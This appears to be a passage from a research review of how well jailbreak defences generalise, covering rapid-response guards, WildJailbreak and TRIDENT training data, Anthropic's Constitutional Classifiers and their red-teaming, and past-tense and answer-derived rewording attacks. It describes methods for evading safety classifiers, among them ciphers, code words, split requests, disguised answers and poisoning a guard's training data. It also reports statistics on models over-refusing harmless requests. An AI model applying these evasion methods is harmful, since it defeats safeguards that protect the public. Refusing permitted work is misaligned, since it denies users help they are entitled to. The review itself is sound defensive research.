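The unseen variants are harder than held-out rewordings because they change an attack's form as well as its words, but easier than held-out strategies because the guard has trained on an earlier version of every attack. For example, training on Caesar ciphers exposes the guard to encoded requests but not to Morse code.

The guard trains on all the strategies together, so training attacks from one strategy also overlap with unseen variants of another. The unseen PAIR variant translates, misspells and garbles words, and the ReNeLLM attacks in training use all three changes. The unseen Crescendo variant encodes messages, as the Cipher attacks in training do, though with different codes. The 93.6% reduction therefore partly measures how well the guard recognises familiar components in new combinations.

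For many-shot attacks, the difference may be even smaller. Llama Guard 2 accepts at most 8,192 tokens, and Peng and colleagues cut the middle out of longer prompts. If the original attacks were already over the limit, adding more examples would hardly change the model's input.

A harder test would remove one strategy from training entirely, as Hawkins and colleagues did with their tactics. Another would let the attack programs search for prompts that get past the updated guard. The benchmark appears to use attacks prepared in advance, and Google DeepMind's results on Gemini show that this can matter a lot. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how the system responds may design attacks to evade it.

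### Varied tactics against more data

Generating a thousand variants of one jailbreak adds new requests but no new strategies. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) started with strategies that many people had devised. GPT-4 identified 105,438 uses of jailbreak tactics in 16,854 user prompts, and the researchers grouped these uses into 5,688 distinct tactics. Language models then rewrote plain harmful requests, using two to seven randomly chosen tactics for each. Filters removed rewrites that had gone off topic or become low-risk, a check that Peng and colleagues did not report.

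The resulting dataset, WildJailbreak, has 262,000 prompts with answers, including plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, ordinary harmless prompts and harmless prompts written like jailbreaks. The team added different parts of it to general training data for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The table shows ASR on new jailbreaks made by the same method and on human-written templates collected by Shen and colleagues. The sizes of the partial datasets are calculated by assuming 50,000 examples of each kind, as in the full run.

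| Added safety data | Examples | ASR, WildJailbreak attacks | ASR, human-written templates | Refusal of harmless prompts written like jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% |
| All four kinds | 20,000 | 4.3% | 22.3% | 4.4% |
| All four kinds | 200,000 | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% |
| Plain prompts only | 100,000 | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.2% |
| Jailbreak-like prompts only | 100,000 | 2.5% | 16.0% | 2.8% |
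| Harmful prompts only | 100,000 | 0.2% | 36.7% | 54.4% |

The kind of data mattered more than the amount. On the human-written templates, 20,000 mixed examples gave about half the ASR of 100,000 plain ones. Using ten times as much mixed data reduced ASR further, but by less. These runs varied the kind and number of prompts but not the number of tactics, so they do not show whether 5,688 tactics are better than 50 in a dataset of the same size.

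Training only on harmful prompts made the model in the last row refuse more than half of the harmless prompts written like jailbreaks. On a standard over-refusal test without jailbreak framings, the same model refused 10.0% of harmless prompts, barely more than the 8.8% for the model trained on all four kinds. A test on WildChat could therefore miss a similar problem in the Rapid Response guard, which was trained on proliferated attacks and ordinary conversations. This evidence is indirect, since WildJailbreak trained a language model to refuse and Rapid Response trained a guard.

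*TRIDENT* (2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of using varied tactics. It compares versions of Llama-3.1-8B trained on the same harmful instructions, disguised either with one tactic throughout or with many. The model trained on many tactics was the safest. It also resisted some tactics that were not in its training data, apparently because they resembled ones that were.

*Beyond Surface-Level Detection* (2025) suggests that a defence's coverage depends on which strategies it is trained on, as well as how many. It trains a defence on the basic operations behind two or three of five attack methods. Operations from ReNeLLM and CodeAttack, which disguises requests as programming tasks, gave especially good protection against unfamiliar attacks, while those from PAIR and FlipAttack gave less.

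Variety does not reliably help outside jailbreaks either. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) describes adding data on other kinds of failure when training guard models to detect misaligned behaviour in conversations. The added data consistently improved detection of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims, but for some other failures it made no difference or made detection worse. These failures differ from one another more than two jailbreak strategies do, which may explain the contrast with *TRIDENT*.

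### Changes in attacks over time

No one seems to have independently replicated the 0-to-1,000 experiment. The closest related evidence comes from Piet and colleagues, who used jailbreaks with known dates. Their detector's miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months without retraining. Retraining it weekly on its own labels kept it as up to date as using human labels did. The jailbreaks people shared evidently changed slowly enough for each week's detector to recognise most of the next week's attacks.

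That supports the assumption behind rapid response that many future attacks will resemble ones already observed. It does not test proliferation, because the detector was trained on real prompts as they arrived. Retraining also did little against attacks unlike any in the data. To find a first example of such an attack, Piet and colleagues propose having human analysts review what their monitoring system flags.

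Even a fast update comes after at least one attack has succeeded. Peng and colleagues therefore consider rapid response better suited to misuse that takes many exchanges than to cases where a single answer could cause serious harm. Rapid response also depends on developers discovering the jailbreak before malicious users exploit it, which is more likely if well-meaning users find and report similar attacks.

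Training on material from attackers creates another risk. *Rapid Poison*, which directly criticizes the framework, reports that attackers can use the observed jailbreaks to tamper with the variants, and that corrupting 1% of the training data is enough to reverse nearly all the guard's decisions on the prompts they target. It also reports that Anthropic uses the framework in its ASL-3 safeguards, a set of stricter protections for its more capable models.

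## Rewording in a deployed safeguard: Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic uses paraphrase and translation to augment the training data for its Constitutional Classifiers, the guard models that protect its Claude models. The classifiers block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Testers have spent thousands of hours trying to get past them. The results are good evidence that the system as a whole works, but only a few experiments bear on what the augmentation contributes.

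### From written rules to training data

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) begin with a constitution, a written list of content the guards should block or allow. In their published example, on chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes acquiring and producing restricted chemicals. The allowed list includes school chemistry, cooking, and even harmful requests on other subjects, such as making a fake ID, because these guards are meant to catch only one kind of harm.

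They build the training data in four steps:

1. A helpful-only model, which is a language model trained to help without being trained to refuse, writes questions for every category on the lists. It then writes harmful and harmless answers.
2. Another language model removes any accidental refusals.
3. Augmentation changes the form of the questions and answers while keeping their meaning.
4. The team adds a pool of ordinary harmless questions and answers.

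Anthropic trains two classifiers on the data. The input classifier reads the user's prompt, and the output classifier scores the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway.

Sharma and colleagues name four kinds of augmentation: translation between languages, paraphrase by a language model, changes to the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), and known jailbreak techniques. They also combine these methods, so one question could go through paraphrase, translation and a role-play framing. They do not list back-translation or synonym substitution.

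Anthropic also starts from different material than most earlier experiments did. It rewords questions that a model wrote from the constitution, whereas Hawkins and colleagues reworded jailbreaks that people had found. Paraphrasing a plain question varies how someone might ask it, and the jailbreak techniques then add the framing, much as in Wu and colleagues' detector. Sharma and colleagues leave out some details to protect the system, and they do not state what share of the data each kind of augmentation produced.

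An early prototype also trained on new attacks that a language model wrote from descriptions of known techniques. The team left these out of a later version because the supposedly harmless examples were too close to the forbidden categories, which made the labels unreliable.

### Transforming harmless prompts too

The prototype's training data included augmented examples of both harmful and harmless content. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a shorter post about the work, also describes augmenting prompts and answers from all the content classes. Neither source gives a reason, but it is probably that a guard could learn to flag the transformation itself if only harmful examples were augmented.

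Suppose that a share π of the training examples is harmful, and that developers translate a share t_h of the harmful examples and a share t_b of the harmless ones. Among the translated examples, the harmful share is

P(harmful | translated) = π t_h / (π t_h + (1 − π) t_b).

If t_b is zero, the result is 1, meaning every translated example is harmful, so the guard can reduce its training error by flagging all French text, including a question about kneading dough. If t_h and t_b are equal, they cancel and the result is π, so translation does not help the guard predict the label. Translating only a few harmless examples is not enough. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, translating half of the harmful ones and 5% of the harmless ones still makes 91% of the translated text harmful.

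Harmful and harmless questions also have to go through the same combinations of rewording. If developers paraphrase some harmless questions and translate others, but do both only to harmful ones, a classifier can learn to treat the combination itself as a sign of harm. Jailbreak framings carry the same risk, as shown when the model trained only on WildJailbreak's harmful prompts refused too many harmless ones.

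Anthropic makes one deliberate exception to the usual assumption that y(T(x)) = y(x). It trains the input classifier to block any attempt to set up a cipher or other code with the model, even if the message is harmless, so encoding a harmless question changes its correct label. This rule is sensible because the output classifier cannot classify an answer it cannot decode, but it blocks some legitimate puzzles.

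Sharma and colleagues trained guards with and without the harmless questions generated from the allowed list, keeping the pool of ordinary harmless text in both cases. Including the questions improved robustness by more than 40%, probably because a guard that recognises harmless chemistry more reliably can use a stricter threshold. The experiment did not test whether transforming the harmless questions contributed to the gain.

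### What the augmentation experiments found

Sharma and colleagues varied the number of transformations and measured the share of attacks the classifiers caught at a fixed false-positive limit. More transformations generally made the classifiers more robust. The results appear in a graph, and the text gives only the direction of the effect, not its size. The runs used a quarter of the full training data, so the gain seems to have come from variety rather than volume.

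This is the most direct evidence that augmentation helps these guards, but it does not separate the effects of paraphrase and translation from those of jailbreak techniques. An added transformation might supply new wording or a new strategy, and the experiments on *WildTeaming* and *TRIDENT* data suggest that new strategies help. Training one guard without paraphrases and another without translations would show what each contributes.

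In a separate experiment, guards trained on more data were substantially more robust, but that benefit may depend on the kind of classifier. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads the protected model's internal activations. The probe did not improve when trained on more than about a quarter of their data.

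Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) reports results for jailbreak proliferation, the method introduced in *Rapid Response*. Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts from the human testing of the prototype and split them by date. Training a new classifier on generated variants of the first half reduced the attack success rate on the second half from 11% to 0.53%. Creating the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, and evaluating it took another one to two hours.

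Splitting by date is a better test than splitting at random, because the later attacks did not exist when people wrote the earlier ones. But all the testers worked on the same ten questions, and some probably contributed to both halves. Anthropic gives no result for training on the first half's original prompts alone, so the benefit of the variants is unknown. The new guard also wrongly flagged 21.5% of a set of difficult biology questions, up from 17.9%, so part of the fall in ASR may come from blocking more biology of every kind. Anthropic expects generating more harmless advanced biology examples to reduce the false positives.

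### Checking that a transformed prompt keeps its request

For their automated tests, Sharma and colleagues checked whether each transformed prompt was still the same request as the original. They had a helpful-only version of Claude answer both and discarded the transformed prompt if the answers overlapped too little.

A helpful-only model rarely refuses, so a prompt fails this check mainly because its request has changed or become unintelligible. The MLJailDe filter tested whether a target model gave a harmful answer, so a prompt could fail either because it had lost its harmful intent or because it no longer got past the model's refusals. A developer who wants a guard to recognise harmful requests could use the helpful-only check to remove mislabelled prompts without discarding weak attacks.

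Sharma and colleagues recommend a similar check for attacks that automated red teaming generates as training data, and warn that low-quality attacks can make a guard worse. They present this as practical experience and note that controlled experiments do not support all of their advice.

The human testing showed that people easily lose the original request while rewording it. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on a random tenth of the testers' prompts. An answer counted as harmful if it had at least half the detail of a typical answer from a helpful-only model.

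| System | ASR |
|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | about 16% |
| Model with ordinary safety training | about 14% |
| With the input classifier added | 2% |
| With both classifiers added | 0.5% |

Even the helpful-only model gave a sufficiently harmful answer to only about one prompt in six. Sharma and colleagues think this is because testers changed the meaning of the questions to get past the safeguards. Labelling every such prompt "harmful" because it began as a harmful question would put many wrong labels into a training set.

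### How well the whole system works

The prototype's testers had ten questions about weapons and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all questions in a field. Sharma and colleagues estimate that 183 active participants spent about 4,700 hours trying (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). The participants submitted 113 reports, but none contained a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of a helpful-only model's answers.

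The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so it was far too strict to deploy. Its robustness is therefore weak evidence of how a usable guard would perform.

In the most successful reports, testers commonly paraphrased harmful questions until they looked innocent, or drew out very long answers that gained points from the automatic grader. Sharma and colleagues think both methods mainly exploited the grading. Innocent-looking paraphrases are also difficult training examples, because a question that is reworded enough actually becomes harmless.

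The team then built a safeguard against chemical weapons misuse that needed less compute to run, using a longer list of allowed content, more training data and more transformations. They tested it on machine-generated jailbreaks and on ordinary use.

| Measure | Without the classifiers | With the classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| ASR on generated jailbreaks | 86% | 4.4% |
| Refusals of ordinary Claude.ai traffic | Baseline | 0.38 percentage points higher |
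| Computing cost | Baseline | 23.7% higher |

The rise in refusals amounts to about 19 of the 5,000 conversations tested and was not statistically significant. Specialists would notice the guards more, because the guards blocked a further 3.4% of users' conversations about chemistry and wrongly flagged 26% of a set of very difficult chemistry questions.

The attack test included 5,681 prompts whose techniques and transformations were absent from the augmentation, which makes it harder than a test on familiar transformations. The whole set had 10,000 prompts, according to the post. If the 4.4% ASR describes that set, about 440 attacks succeeded. Even if all of them were among the unfamiliar prompts, the ASR on those prompts would be 7.7%. The system therefore generalised well beyond the exact transformations in its training data.

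Augmentation may not fully explain that. The output classifier did better on unfamiliar attacks than on familiar ones, and Sharma and colleagues suggest two reasons. The prompts were new to the input classifier, but the resulting answers may still have resembled those in the output classifier's training data. Many of the new jailbreaks also made the model's answers worse, which may have made them look more suspicious. The input classifier gives a clearer test of generalisation from reworded prompts, and larger models had a smaller gap between familiar and unfamiliar attacks.

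The 4.4% is also less precise than an estimate from 10,000 independent prompts, because the prompts all concern the same ten questions. If results for two prompts about the same question had a correlation of only 0.1, the set would be equivalent to about 99 independent prompts, and the margin of error would grow from 0.4 to about 4 percentage points. The fall from 86% would still be far too large to attribute to sampling error.

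In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to make a version of Claude guarded by classifiers answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Four participants succeeded on all eight after an estimated 3,700 hours of collective effort, and Anthropic judged one of their methods a universal jailbreak. Successful methods included codes, role-play and replacing sensitive words with innocent ones. These replacements were code words rather than synonyms, so ordinary synonym substitution would not have produced them as training examples.

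### The 2026 successor

Anthropic's next version changed the architecture, but Cunningham and colleagues trained its classifiers on synthetic data made in the same way as before. They report no new experiment on paraphrase or translation.

Further testing of the earlier system had revealed two weaknesses. Attackers could split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces spread across a longer text, or get the model to disguise its answer so that the output classifier did not recognise it as harmful. More augmentation could do little about the second weakness, because if a disguised answer reads exactly like a harmless one, its correct label depends on the prompt, and a classifier that reads only answers cannot learn to tell the two apart.

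Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the separate guards with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. They then reduced compute by screening all traffic with a classifier that needs less of it and passing only suspicious exchanges to the main one. In the final version, this first classifier is the linear probe. A high-risk vulnerability in the table is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

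| System | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Refusals of ordinary traffic | Relative cost of the guards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final version with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final version needs much less compute. The evidence that it is more robust is weaker, because testers made fewer attempts against it (198,000). At the earlier design's rate, that many attempts would produce about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Some of the questions and rewards also changed between tests.

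No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final version in about 1,700 hours. Experts outside the reward programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, but needed considerable effort and automated tools. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that government testers also found a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges to evade detection. This finding led Anthropic to rethink the design instead of only patching that attack.

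Some published accounts of other developers' safeguards leave open how much the developers reword attacks that people have found. Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe training Gemini on automatically generated injection attacks. Cunningham and colleagues cite two OpenAI system cards from 2025 for a two-stage guard whose first stage checks whether a conversation is about biology. Sharma and colleagues give Meta's Llama 3 as an example of a model fine-tuned on attacks that red-teamers found.

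Sharma and colleagues had also tried fine-tuning a language model on successful attacks. In preliminary experiments, the model's refusals did not reliably carry over to new settings, for example from ordinary text to code, which was one reason they turned to separate classifiers.

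## Whether refusal training carries over to new phrasings: past-tense and answer-derived questions

Two experiments from 2024 measured how well a model's refusals carry over from one wording of a harmful request to another. Both used the 100 requests in JailbreakBench, a public benchmark covering ten kinds of harm, from malware to harassment. The better-defended models refused nearly all of these requests in their original wording. The requests have no jailbreak framing, so the rewording had no existing attack to preserve and acted as the attack itself when it drew a harmful answer.

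### Moving the request into the past

In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to rewrite each harmful request as a question about the past. To use a harmless example, "Explain how to knead dough" would become "How did bakers knead dough in the 1920s?" They tried 20 rewordings of each request and counted the attack as successful if at least one drew a harmful answer. They then repeated the test with questions about the future. The table gives attack success rates (ASR) as scored by GPT-4, their main judge.

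| Model | Plain request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0% | 74% | 59% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 6% | 82% | 39% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 83% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% |
| o1-mini | 3% | 84% | 45% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 56% |

The twenty tries do not explain this result, although they raise the success rate of any attack that sometimes works. With a single past-tense rewording per request, ASR on GPT-4o was 57%. Repeating the plain request works far less often. In the second experiment, from *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024) sent GPT-4o each of the 100 plain requests 100 times and got harmful answers to only three of them.

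The attack worked much better on some requests than on others. If each request had the same independent 57% chance per try, practically all would have succeeded within 20 tries, but 12 never did. For most models, the attack nearly always succeeded on malware, fraud, economic harm and government decision-making, and succeeded less often on harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that requests in the second group contain more obvious warning words. They also noticed that the attack worked less well on very specific tasks, such as writing a poem glorifying a particular event. A question about the past asks for facts, so it is poorly suited to requesting a new piece of writing.

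That raises a doubt about intent preservation, because a question about how people once did something is not always a request for help doing it now. The judges' disagreement suggests that this affected the results. GPT-4, as judge, put ASR at 88% on GPT-4o and 53% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A second judge, Llama-3 70B, was told to count an answer only if it gave specific details that addressed the original request, and it put ASR at 65% and 25%. Many of the o1 models' answers were also too general to be of much use to an attacker. Even by the stricter count, however, the past-tense rewording worked on GPT-4o for most requests.

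Earlier safety work against other attacks gave little protection. R2D2's developers trained it specifically to resist GCG's optimised strings, but it did worst of all on past-tense questions. GCG strings taken from another model had an ASR of only 1% on GPT-4o. The o1 models had an input filter as well as refusal training, and the filter blocked 78% of the plain requests but only 27% of the past-tense ones.

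It is unclear why the past tense works better than the future tense. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that harmful requests about future or hypothetical events may be more common in refusal training examples, or that models may treat questions about history as more innocent. The second explanation fits summaries of o1's reasoning, which often described a request as possibly harmful and then treated it as historical. The paper's appendix prints the past-tense instruction where the future-tense one should be, so readers cannot check how closely the two instructions matched.

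### Training on past-tense refusals

Andriushchenko and Flammarion then tested whether training could teach a model to refuse past-tense requests. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense rewordings of 50 of the requests, each paired with the same one-sentence refusal, and kept the other 50 requests for testing. They also added ordinary conversations, in varying numbers, so that the model would not learn to refuse everything. They measured over-refusal with 100 harmless requests on the same topics as the harmful ones.

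The numbers of conversations in the table are calculated from the reported shares.

| Past-tense refusals in the training mix | Ordinary conversations | Past-tense ASR, GPT-4 judge | Past-tense ASR, Llama-3 70B judge | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | 74% | 47% | 3% |
| 2% | about 19,300 | 24% | 10% | 6% |
| 5% | about 7,500 | 0% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | about 3,500 | 2% | 0% | 32% |
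| 30% | about 900 | 0% | 0% | 61% |

A few hundred examples stopped the attack almost entirely on requests the model had not seen in training. ASR on plain requests stayed between 0% and 2%. With 50 test requests, a measured rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%, but the fall from 74% is far too large to be due to chance. The comparison is slightly uneven because the 74% appears to come from all 100 requests; the other two judges' baseline figures, 47% and 73%, are impossible with 50 requests.

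Every mix that brought ASR close to zero also made the model refuse many more harmless requests. When refusals made up 5% of the mix, the model refused 22 of the 100 harmless requests, up from three. Larger shares increased over-refusal much further without improving safety. Every mix contained the same 394 refusals, so the extra over-refusal came from having fewer ordinary conversations to balance them. The 2% mix may be the better choice, since it cut ASR by two thirds and refused only six harmless requests, too few to distinguish from the original three. For comparison, Llama-3 8B had an ASR of 27% and refused 19% of the same harmless requests.

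The single refusal sentence may have made the model refuse more harmless requests. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), replacing one stock refusal sentence in the training data with 15 varied ones made models more willing to answer harmless requests that look harmful. Training only on explanations of why a request is harmful, with no refusal sentence, worked even better.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion report testing the fine-tuned models only on plain and past-tense requests, not on future-tense requests, ordinary paraphrases or other rewordings. The experiment therefore shows that refusals of past-tense questions carry over to new past-tense requests, but not whether they carry over to other phrasings. GPT-3.5 Turbo also wrote the rewordings for both training and testing, so the fine-tuned models could have learned patterns specific to its wording. The future-tense questions already existed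 and had an ASR of 25% on the original model, so running them on the fine-tuned models would have been a simple check.

The over-refusal figures also leave out the users most likely to notice the change, such as history students. A model trained on hundreds of past-tense questions followed by refusals might start refusing their harmless questions too. The harmless test requests were the standard ones from JailbreakBench, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion do not mention putting any of them into the past tense. Anthropic's practice of transforming harmless examples along with harmful ones addresses this risk. Here, it would mean adding harmless past-tense questions with helpful answers to the training data.

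### Paraphrases and questions derived from answers

Addepalli and colleagues compared two ways of finding new wordings. In the first, GPT-4o paraphrased each request about 1,000 times. In the second, a model without safety training answered each request, and GPT-4o wrote questions that would lead to those answers, again about 1,000 per request. Neither method involved asking GPT-4o to look for jailbreaks or using feedback from the target models.

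They counted a request as a success if at least one of its questions drew a harmful answer in three of four tries.

| Target model | ASR, paraphrases | ASR, answer-derived questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 41% | 82% |
| GPT-3.5 | 66% | 93% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 36% | 82% |

The 41% is the share of the 100 requests for which at least one of about 1,000 paraphrases succeeded, not the share of paraphrases that succeeded. A separate test on six models comes closer to the single-try success rate, because it counts how many questions succeeded when each model answered each question once, at the least random setting.

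| Target model | Plain requests answered harmfully | Paraphrases that worked | Answer-derived questions that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 2.2% | 3.6% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0% | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 29% | 26.4% | 12.3% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 11% | 18.2% | 7.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 35% | 35.7% | 9.5% |

The first three models refused every plain request and rarely answered a paraphrase. The last three often answered the plain request, so their results are weaker evidence about whether refusals carry over. GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B answered a paraphrase about as often as the original wording. Their high ASR over 1,000 paraphrases mostly reflects weak refusals and many tries.

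Starting from the same 100 requests, one past-tense rewording jailbroke GPT-4o 57% of the time, and one ordinary paraphrase did so 2.2% of the time. The two teams used different judges, so the ratio is approximate, but the gap is too wide for the difference in judges to explain. The kind of rewording can evidently matter much more than the number of rewordings. A developer who had tested GPT-4o on a few ordinary paraphrases of each request would have concluded that its refusals carried over well to new phrasings.

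The judge's errors are a particular concern when every request gets 1,000 chances. GPT-4o mini, the judge that Addepalli and colleagues chose, wrongly marked 10.5% of safe answers as unsafe on a test set with human labels. It probably makes fewer mistakes on flat refusals, which are easy to recognise. But if it misjudged even 0.1% of safe answers, and the errors were independent, about 63% of requests would get at least one false success in 1,000 questions. Requiring three harmful answers out of four guards against random errors, but not against an answer that the judge misreads every time.

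Answer-derived questions also outperform paraphrases under a stricter count, so their advantage is unlikely to rest on isolated mistakes. On GPT-4o, 68 requests had at least ten successful answer-derived questions, while 38 had at least ten successful paraphrases. The advantage also does not depend on one particular generator. When the team used Gemini-based models for all the writing, ASR on Gemma-2 9B was between 86% and 88% for answer-derived questions and 63% for paraphrases.

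### Why answer-derived questions differ more from the original

A question written from an answer can ask about details that the original request doesn't mention, while a paraphrase can only restate the request. For example, a paraphrase of "How long should I knead the dough?" might ask for the right kneading time. An answer might explain that dough is ready when a thin piece stretches without tearing. A question derived from that answer could be "Why does my dough tear when I stretch it?", which mentions neither kneading nor time.

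Addepalli and colleagues measured this difference with text embeddings. They compared each question with its original request by cosine similarity, and calculated the diversity of a whole set as

D = log |det K|, where Kᵢⱼ = cos(e(xᵢ), e(xⱼ))

and e(x) is the embedding of question x. If two questions have identical embeddings, two rows of the matrix K are identical and its determinant is zero, so near-copies pull D down sharply. The answer-derived sets were more diverse, while the paraphrases were closer on average to the original request.

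Distance from the original question only partly explains why the answer-derived questions succeeded. The team also measured GPT-3.5's ASR using only questions above a minimum similarity to the original. ASR fell as they raised the minimum, but at 0.7 it was still close to 80% for the answer-derived questions, well above the ASR for paraphrases at the same minimum.

Addepalli and colleagues suggest that the added details are responsible. They picture a safety-trained model as an unrestricted model behind a filter trained to react to certain words in the request. A paraphrase keeps those words or close equivalents, so the filter usually still catches it. Details from an answer add words that refusal training never linked to harm. This is an intuition, and the team did not test it by examining the models' internals.

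Some of the successes may be answers the model was right to give, because a question about one detail may be less harmful than the original request. The judge compared each answer with the new question, whereas earlier experiments, including the past-tense study, used the original request. The judge was supposed to mark answers to harmless questions as safe, but an answer to a question that had drifted to a different or milder harm could still count as a success. The 82% therefore measures how often a harmful answer turned up for questions close to a request that GPT-4 may have refused. An attacker might still not get what the original request asked for.

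Answer-derived questions also kept working after further rewording. Against a defence that replaces words with synonyms, their ASR on GPT-3.5 fell from 95% to 84%, while PAIR's fell from 71% to 21%. This makes sense if the questions depend more on their subject matter than on their exact wording. The comparison probably overstates their robustness, though, because each request had about 1,000 questions and only one had to work after the rewording.

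### How far paraphrases reach as training data

No model in this study was trained on paraphrases or answer-derived questions, so their value for training is an inference. Most ordinary paraphrases would probably teach a model like GPT-4o very little about refusal, because it already refused about 98% of them. The successful paraphrases, which are the useful training examples, were also unevenly spread. A third of the requests had none, while six requests had at least 100 each and together supplied more than a quarter of the total. A developer who paraphrases every request equally would mostly produce prompts the model already refuses.

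Paraphrases are more useful for training a model with weaker refusals, such as GPT-3.5, which gave harmful answers to about a quarter of them. But GPT-3.5 also failed on 29% of the plain requests, so the obvious first step would be to add those to its training data. Addepalli and colleagues suspect that the developers of the three stronger models had already trained them on JailbreakBench or similar requests, since these models still refused almost all of the plain requests after 100 tries.

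Answer-derived questions would extend the training data further from the original requests, but they shouldn't be labelled "refuse" automatically, because each may ask about only one detail of an answer. If the dough question stood for a harmful one, someone would have to decide whether asking about tearing is harmful on its own. Training a model to refuse such questions without checking them could cause a lot of over-refusal.

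The past-tense experiment gives some support to a more selective approach, in which developers find a kind of rewording that the model handles badly and train on it. Fewer than 400 examples were enough to fix one such weakness in GPT-3.5. However, it is hard to know which rewordings to look for. Changing the tense is an ordinary one, yet GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the o1 models were all released without a reliable defence against it. In *LLM Safety Training & Semantically Related Natural Prompts*, a talk about the second study, Addepalli (2025) concludes that safety training generalises only partially, and that many natural prompts close to each original still get through.

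### Tests on newer models

All these figures come from models released by the end of 2024, and comparable ones for the leading chat models of 2026 are hard to find. *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise* (OpenAI, 2025) reports the most informative later test, from the summer of 2025. It used 60 forbidden questions, each in roughly 20 variations that included the past tense. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were generally robust, but the past tense was the attack that worked best on them. OpenAI's o3 resisted it better, while it worked much more consistently on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

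OpenAI does not report success rates for individual attacks, so it is impossible to tell how much the gap had narrowed since 2024. Its staff also found that the automatic grader made many errors, especially on the Claude models. Some answers are hard to grade. In one published failure, both Claude models answered a question about how people had promoted racism in the past by outlining discriminatory laws and propaganda, much as a history textbook might. OpenAI counts this as a successful jailbreak, but a reader could reasonably disagree.

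*PAST2HARM* (Mukhopadhyay, 2026) reports that past-tense prompts still got forbidden images from recent Google and OpenAI image generators, and that future-tense prompts were again less effective. The low success rates in *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* do not show whether chat models resist past-tense prompts, because that study used persuasive appeals and measured success per attempt instead of per request.

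A good result on past-tense questions would also be weaker evidence now than in 2024 that refusal training carries over to new phrasings. The attack is now standard in safety tests, so developers can train against it directly, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion did. A model that resists it may have learned to recognise harmful requests in any wording, or only those in the past tense. Testing the model with an unpublished rewording would distinguish the two.

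### Harmless requests that fail in only one wording

Refusals that depend on wording also affect people with harmless requests. In *When Safety Blocks Sense*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) built ParaGuard, a collection of prompts for studying models that accept one wording of a harmless request and refuse another. They took 2,000 prompts from three existing collections of harmless requests that tend to trigger refusals, and wrote five variants of each. After automatic checks, 10,724 prompts remained.

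A refusal count doesn't show whether a model refuses a request in every phrasing. Mistral-7B refused 499 of the prompts. If each request was worded six ways, those refusals could come from about 83 requests that the model refused in all six wordings, or from 499 requests that it refused in only one. In the second case, a user could get an answer by rephrasing.

To capture this, Anonto and colleagues compared each refused prompt with the five most similar prompts that the model had accepted. For each pair they calculated a confusion score,

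C = 0.4 × drift + 0.1 × probability shift + 0.5 × perplexity contrast.

Drift measures how much the representations of the words differ between the two prompts. Probability shift measures the change in the model's next-word predictions, and perplexity contrast measures how much harder one prompt is for the model to predict than the other. A refusal counted as severely confused if its average score over the five pairs was at least 0.75.

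| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Severely confused share of those refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 50.1% |
| o3 | 8.2% | 29.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.3% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.7% | 0.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.7% | 40.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.8% | 6.1% |

Mistral-7B and Qwen3 8B refused almost the same number of prompts but had very different confusion scores. Anonto and colleagues conclude that a model can refuse more often without becoming less consistent.

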